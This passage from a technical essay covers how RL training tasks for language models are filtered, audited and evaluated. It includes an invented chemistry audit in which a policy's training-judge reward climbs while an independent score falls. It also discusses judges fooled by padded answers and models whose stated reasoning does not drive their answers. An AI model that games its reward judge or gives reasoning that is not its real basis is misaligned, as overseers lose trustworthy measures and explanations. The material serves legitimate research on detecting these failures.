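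A few scoring errors of one kind can change how a model handles that kind of question. Yue (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or decline. Changing just twelve verdicts, all on capitals of former states, raised the refusal rate on new questions of that type from 5% to 90%. The usual overall accuracy and refusal figures didn't reveal the loss.

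### What a difficulty filter keeps

Builders often drop tasks that the policy always or never solves. For *Magistral* (2025), Mistral sampled 16 solutions to each problem and removed the problems at both extremes, then repeated the process with a stronger model. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) gives another reason to drop tasks that a strong model never solves: many are ambiguous or have wrong answers.

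But faulty tasks can also have mixed results, and the filter keeps those. Suppose a batch has 900 sound tasks and 100 questions with two equally good answers, one of which is the target. The policy always solves 500 of the sound tasks, never solves 200 and sometimes solves 200. On the ambiguous questions, it gives each answer half the time, so about 99 of them have mixed results in eight attempts. The filter keeps 200 sound tasks and 99 ambiguous ones, which raises the ambiguous share from 10% to 33%. The filter also keeps a task with a wrong answer key if the policy sometimes makes the same mistake. If the policy makes that mistake in two of eight attempts and answers correctly in the other six, training rewards the two mistakes and discourages the six correct answers.

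Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, looked for such faults in SWE-Gym, a collection of real software tasks. Two language models examined each test and wrote alternative repairs that followed the task description. A task was faulty if its tests rejected a reasonable repair. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those a 9-billion-parameter model never solved were faulty, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved.

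Here the filter did lower the share of faulty tasks, from 28% to 19%, because an overly strict test usually makes a task impossible. But the tasks it removed had hardly affected training. With or without the filter, about a fifth of the groups with mixed rewards came from faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved. In one such task, the description asked for a warning without specifying its wording, but the test required the original sentence. All eight rollouts added a warning, and the two that passed had reproduced that sentence, possibly from memory.

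The researchers trained the model on different versions of the 512 tasks, three times each:

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified, 397 tasks | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original sample | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited tasks of the same difficulty | 62.6% | 56.2% |

Averaged over the two benchmarks, every run on audited tasks gained more than every run on the original sample, although individual runs overlapped before averaging. The audit mainly checked for tests that were too strict. At every level of difficulty, about a quarter of the repairs that passed the tests were wrong. Adding tests that caught some of these wrong repairs did not detectably change the scores.

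The exact difficulty cutoff may matter less. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) compared two similar filters that removed 5.0% and 27.6% of the usable training signal. The resulting models differed by less than one point, though the experiment was too small to measure a difference of that size.

### An audit of 1,000 tasks

The following batch, including its numbers and limits, is invented for illustration. It has 1,000 tasks, each from a different recent chemistry article. The policy reads a passage with one fact removed and gives a short answer to a question about that fact. A judge then compares the answer with the target.

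In each of the first four steps, the builder removes the faulty tasks, or discards the whole batch if more than a fifth of the tasks tested are faulty. A fault that common probably comes from how the tasks were built, so the remaining tasks are likely to have milder versions of it.

1. Remove the passage and give the policy only the question. It answers 120 correctly in at least two of eight attempts. Those questions give the answer away or ask for general knowledge. This leaves 880.
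2. Remove the question and have the policy guess the missing fact from the passage. It succeeds on 50, where the passage probably repeats the answer or makes it too obvious. (For multiple-choice tasks, this step is a choices-only test, and for search questions, the builder checks whether an agent names the answer before finding evidence.) This leaves 830.
3. Run the recall test on the articles, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flags 40, about the number to expect by chance if the policy has memorised none of them. The builder drops them anyway, which leaves 790. A count of 200 would mean that the policy knows much of the source.
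4. Have a strong model from another developer solve each complete task without the target, then look for other answers that fit. It produces a different answer for 150 tasks, and a chemist reads them all. In 70 cases the answer is the target in other words, in 60 it is also valid or the target is wrong, and in 20 the solver made a mistake. The builder removes the 60, which leaves 730, and uses the 70 rewordings to test the judge.
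5. Apply the difficulty filter, then check a sample by hand. The policy sometimes solves 300 of the tasks, and the chemist answers 100 of these before looking at the targets. Six turn out to be faulty, so the true share is probably between 2% and 13%. More than ten would be a reason to discard the batch, and so would several faults of the same kind, even if the total were low. The chemist also writes 100 bad answers, including empty, padded and nearly correct ones. If the judge accepts more than one or two, the builder replaces the judge and keeps the tasks.
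6. Train on the 300 tasks, and score 1,000 responses from each checkpoint with a verifier that plays no part in training. Here it is a judge from another developer that answers each question itself before seeing the response and the target. The chemist reads a sample of the responses too, since one text can fool both judges.

The last step gives these results:

| Training step | Training judge | Independent judge |
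|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| 200 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| 300 | 0.71 | 0.43 |

Up to step 200, most of the gain is real, although the gap has started to widen. Between steps 200 and 300, the reward rises by 0.13 while the independent score falls by 0.08, so the builder stops training and returns to the step 200 checkpoint. The chemist then reads the responses that only the training judge accepted. If they share a trick, the builder can repair the judge and reuse the tasks. If most of them match wrong targets, the hand check missed a fault in the tasks, and the builder discards the batch.

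## Testing whether the training helps with open-ended work

An audit like the one above can show that a policy has become better at filling gaps in chemistry articles. Builders usually hope for more than that. Their claims fall into three groups:

- The policy improves at the constructed task, on new examples made in the same way.
- It improves at other questions with known answers, such as exam questions.
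- It improves at open-ended work, such as writing a report or planning an experiment.

A policy could fill gaps well and do better in a chemistry exam without planning better experiments, so each claim needs its own test. Most of the studies covered so far tested questions with known answers:

| Training | Test afterwards | What the test can support |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability rewards for proofs (Kwiatkowski and colleagues) | Predicting new proofs | The constructed task, with no gain over imitation |
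| Golden Goose's hidden passages | Mathematics, coding and science benchmarks | Other questions with known answers |
| RLPT's missing sentences | Knowledge and mathematics benchmarks | Other questions with known answers |
| Backward-written search questions | BrowseComp and similar benchmarks | Other questions with known answers |
| Injected bugs | Real bug reports with tests | Other tasks with a mechanical check |
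| RARO's critic | GPT-5 compared poems | Open-ended work, in a model's opinion |
| Next-chapter plans (Gurung and Lapata) | Readers compared chapters | Open-ended work |
| SpyRL (Wang and colleagues) | Doctoral students ranked stories | Open-ended work |

### Research plans and hidden criteria

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest direct evidence about open-ended work. The policy gets a research goal and writes a plan for reaching it. The withheld target is a list of criteria drawn from a paper that pursued the same goal.

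1. One language model, Llama 4 Maverick, reads a paper and picks out up to three insights. For each, it writes a goal describing the problem the researchers faced, 15 criteria for a good plan, and a reference plan.
2. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, cuts the criteria to ten and keeps the best example from each paper.
3. The policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, sees only the goal. Its plan may have at most 750 words.
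4. A frozen copy of the same model grades the plan, with the criteria and the reference plan in view. For each criterion, it checks the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines. These cover faults such as vagueness, overlooked flaws and needless expense. The plan meets the criterion only if the grader finds no violation.
5. The reward is the share of criteria met, minus 1 if the plan is too long or in the wrong format.

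The policy and the grader start as the same model, so the grader's main advantage is the extra information it is given. The researchers trained one version on goals from 6,872 machine learning papers accepted at two leading conferences, another on medical papers, and a third on preprints from eight quantitative fields.

The grader's scores rose throughout training, but the scores from Claude Sonnet 4 began to lag behind after about step 120. The later plans contained more unnecessary detail, which may have led the grader to score them too highly. The researchers therefore used the model from step 100.

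They then recruited 25 machine learning experts to compare the trained model's plans with the original model's. Three experts judged the plans for each of 100 goals and had 45 minutes for each comparison, or 225 hours in total.

| Question | Judgements favouring the trained model |
|---|---|
| Which plan would be more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which better meets the stated requirements? | 77.1% |
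| Which would probably lead to better results? | 73.4% |
| Which investigates more thoroughly? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

The margin of error on the overall figure is about 5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. The average score rose modestly, from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. When all three experts agreed, they favoured the trained model 31 times and the original twice. If each expert had independently favoured the trained model 70% of the time, the expected split would be about 34 to 3. The experts therefore tended to favour the trained model, but showed little agreement about particular pairs beyond what that general preference would produce.

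### Whether a plan that meets the criteria is a good plan

The experts rated 84% of the criteria as necessary for a good plan, which leaves one or two doubtful criteria in a typical list of ten. But a plan can meet every necessary condition and still be bad, for example because it costs too much or tests an uninteresting idea.

One goal is to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools, and the plan has to revise it automatically, based on the models' attempts to use the tools. About half of the ten criteria repeat requirements like these from the goal, so part of the reward is for following instructions. That fits the experts' answers, where the largest gain was in meeting the stated requirements.

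The other criteria cover things the goal doesn't mention. One requires the method to explore varied situations, which almost any good plan would do. Another requires it to decide when to stop by comparing consecutive versions of the documentation. This looks more like the paper's own solution, and a plan with a different sensible stopping rule could lose the point. Matching a single hidden text has the same problem in a more severe form.

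A smaller experiment gives another reason for caution. Claude Sonnet 4 found that the reference plans met only 24.1% of the criteria, while plans from a trained 4-billion-parameter model met 29.7%. The reference plans are Llama 4 Maverick's summaries of work accepted at leading conferences, and Goel and colleagues explain that these summaries were vague and left out important details. The score therefore depends heavily on how detailed a plan is, as well as on the quality of the idea.

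Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts were only predicting which would give better results. The researchers also left the choice of goal to people, and choosing a worthwhile problem is a large part of research. The study is good evidence that the training produced more thorough plans that experts would rather hand to a student, but it is weaker evidence that the resulting research would be better, particularly as the plans also became more complicated.

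### Transfer to medicine and other sciences

The model trained on medical papers also improved on goals from other fields, by 15% in machine learning and 17.5% on the preprints, relative to the original model. But three language models did the scoring, using criteria extracted in the same way as the training criteria. The evaluation therefore resembles the constructed task in a new field more than it resembles a separate test of research planning.

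Goel and colleagues also had the three models compare plans directly. These are the shares of comparisons that favoured the trained model, with each version tested in its own field:

| Field | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 62.2% | 51.8% | 80.0% |
| Preprints | 55.9% | 29.3% | 64.8% |
| Medicine | 60.7% | 28.5% | 69.1% |

Claude preferred the original model's plans about 70% of the time outside machine learning. But it was nearly neutral in machine learning, where the human experts clearly favoured the trained model, so its preference elsewhere isn't decisive either. Doctors would have to compare the medical plans to settle the question.

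### Newer tests with human readers

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, hid sections of research papers, continuations of stories and sections of Wikipedia articles. Before training, they checked whether strong judges could recognise the human original as better. In direct comparisons, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 preferred model-written paper sections to the published ones 63.5% to 84.6% of the time. When the judges used model-generated criteria for each paper, the model-written section always won. Those criteria listed so much of the paper's content that they favoured a section that resembled a short version of the whole paper.

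The researchers therefore had a model repeatedly revise the instructions for generating criteria until human originals scored higher on the criteria than model-written text. They then trained Qwen3.5-27B against these criteria. In blind comparisons with the untrained model, they preferred the trained model 16 to 2 on sections of their own papers and 19 to 1 on stories.

A split as uneven as 16 to 2 would occur by chance only about once in 760 trials. Bias is a bigger concern, because the judges had designed the training and knew what it encouraged. Even with the labels hidden, they may have recognized the trained model by its longer sentences. In the stories, its sentences averaged 27 words, compared with 13 for the untrained model and 17 for the human authors.

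The Wikipedia training was much less successful. On a scale where the human text scores 10, the model went from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. The researchers blame a weak training judge. Another possible reason is that the policy got only the article's title and the section's heading, so it had to supply the facts from memory, and better criteria can't add facts it never learned.

*Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used reconstruction without changing the model's weights. A model rewrites an episode of a short online drama from an outline, and a second model compares the result with the human script. A third model turns the differences into written rules for the next attempt.

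Five readers compared scripts written with and without the rules for 15 episodes of unseen dramas. They preferred the scripts written with the rules in 49 of the 75 judgements, preferred those written without them in 17, and called 9 ties. But two of the readers were authors of the paper, and they favoured the scripts written with the rules 25 to 3. The three outside practitioners favoured them 24 to 14, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in seven. In a separate comparison, the readers preferred the human scripts to those written with the rules, 47 to 21, and often complained of unnatural dialogue.

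As a control, the researchers also had a model write rules directly from the same human scripts, without attempting to reconstruct them. Of the professional human scripts, 62% stopped in the middle of an action. The model's scripts did so 34% of the time with no rules, 32% with the directly written rules and 67% with the rules from reconstruction. Comparing an attempt with the hidden original therefore taught the model something that reading the original didn't, though human readers didn't compare the two sets of rules.

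*ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) reports a strong result in medicine from a related method, which trained a version of Gemini 3.5 Flash on consultations with simulated patients. One patient has swollen lips and says she takes "a blood pressure pill", but names it only if the model asks directly. The name matters because some blood pressure drugs cause this kind of swelling. The grader has the facts of the case and scores the whole consultation.

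Clinicians who didn't know which model was which preferred the trained one in 87.6% of 97 cases. It also did better on cancer cases, which were absent from its training. The cases are invented, but the grader still has the information the policy must find out, as it would if the task were to reconstruct a real document. The researchers say the model still needs testing with real patients.

### Better answers without better reasoning

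A higher score on final answers doesn't show that the policy's written reasoning has improved, or even that the policy uses it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) introduces one measure of the reasoning's quality and another of whether the policy uses it.

Causal Importance of Reasoning, or CIR, measures whether the answer depends on the reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each token and force the model to answer at once:

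$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k,\ p_T)$$

Here $T$ is the length of the reasoning in tokens, and $p_k$ is the probability of the model's final answer after the first $k$ tokens. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the probability stays at 0.9 throughout, CIR is 0 because the reasoning didn't change it. If the probability stays at 0.1 for the first 80% of the reasoning and then jumps to 0.9, CIR is about 0.29, using natural logarithms.

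Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether an outsider can follow the reasoning. The researchers delete the answer from the text and have GPT-4o mini work it out twice, once with the question and once from the reasoning alone. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. The test is lenient because reasoning with missing steps can pass.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the final answer. Accuracy improved overall, but CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. By the end, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so on those tasks the model's answer was usually fixed before its reasoning began.

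They then trained the model to answer immediately, without reasoning. On the tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, this worked about as well as training with reasoning. On the other tasks, accuracy was 0.18 higher on average when the model was trained with reasoning.

Two remedies helped. On eight tasks where both measures were near zero, the researchers had the model imitate reasoning by a stronger model, o3-mini, before reinforcement learning, with the final answers left out. With 64 examples per task, CIR after reinforcement learning reached about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without the examples, and SR reached about 0.65, compared with under 0.1. Adding CIR or SR to the reward also improved both measures, with little effect on accuracy.

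These results come from small models solving puzzles. A low CIR also doesn't mean that a model isn't reasoning, because it may reason internally. Internal reasoning may be good enough for a puzzle, but a research plan or a diagnosis is useful partly because a person can check the reasons for it. A reward for the final answer does nothing to ensure that the stated reasons are the real ones.

### Designing a fair test

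A fair test of transfer would compare the trained policy with several alternatives, each of which removes a rival explanation for the improvement:

| Control | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| Give every version equal computing, including the cost of rollouts | More training of any kind would have helped |
| Fine-tune a copy on the same source text | The policy benefited from the text, not the reward |
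| Train a copy with random rewards | The training drew out an existing habit |
| Repeat the experiment with another model family | The result depends on a quirk of one family |
| Test in a format absent from training | The policy only got used to the format |
| Have people compare the results blind | The outputs please judge models without being better |

The fine-tuning control has to use good text. When Goel and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate the reference plans, the share of criteria it met fell from 12.0% to 3.4%. This shows that imitating vague summaries is harmful, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning beats fine-tuning on the papers themselves. For mathematical solutions, training a model to imitate a good mixture of text worked better than rewarding it for predicting that text, as an earlier section described.

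For research plans, a builder could add a stricter random-reward control in which the grader uses criteria from an unrelated goal. A thorough plan would still earn some reward, but tailoring it to its own goal would give no advantage. Goel and colleagues ran a similar test with the smaller model. Training it with only the seven general guidelines, without the hidden criteria, raised its score from 12.0% to 20.9%, about half the gain from the full method, which reached 29.7%.

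The researchers also trained Llama and Gemma models and found improvements in both, though only model judges scored those plans. To test another format, a builder could have the policy find the flaws in someone else's plan. In the blind comparison, outputs should be of similar length, and readers should guess which outputs came from the trained model. If they guess correctly most of the time, the comparison isn't blind. None of the human comparisons in this section included a model trained on random rewards.

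The number of judgements needed depends on how strong a preference the builder wants to detect. Let $p$ be the true share of judgements that favour the trained policy. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real preference, the number of independent judgements is roughly

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

| True preference | Judgements needed |
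|---|---|
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | about 194 |
| 70% | about 47 |

A hundred judgements are too few to reliably detect a 60% preference. Even a 60 to 40 split isn't quite convincing, because chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time.

Judgements of the same pair aren't independent, because readers partly agree. With $m$ readers per pair and a correlation of $\rho$ between their judgements, the builder needs $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times as many judgements as if they were independent. For three readers and a correlation of 0.2, which is close to the agreement in the screenwriting study, that factor is 1.4. The builder then needs about 272 judgements, or three readers for each of 91 pairs, plus extra for ties.

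At 45 minutes per judgement, comparing the trained policy with just one alternative takes about 205 hours of expert time. Few builders can get that much expert time for every control. They can instead use model judges to find the strongest control, then have human readers compare only that one with the trained policy.
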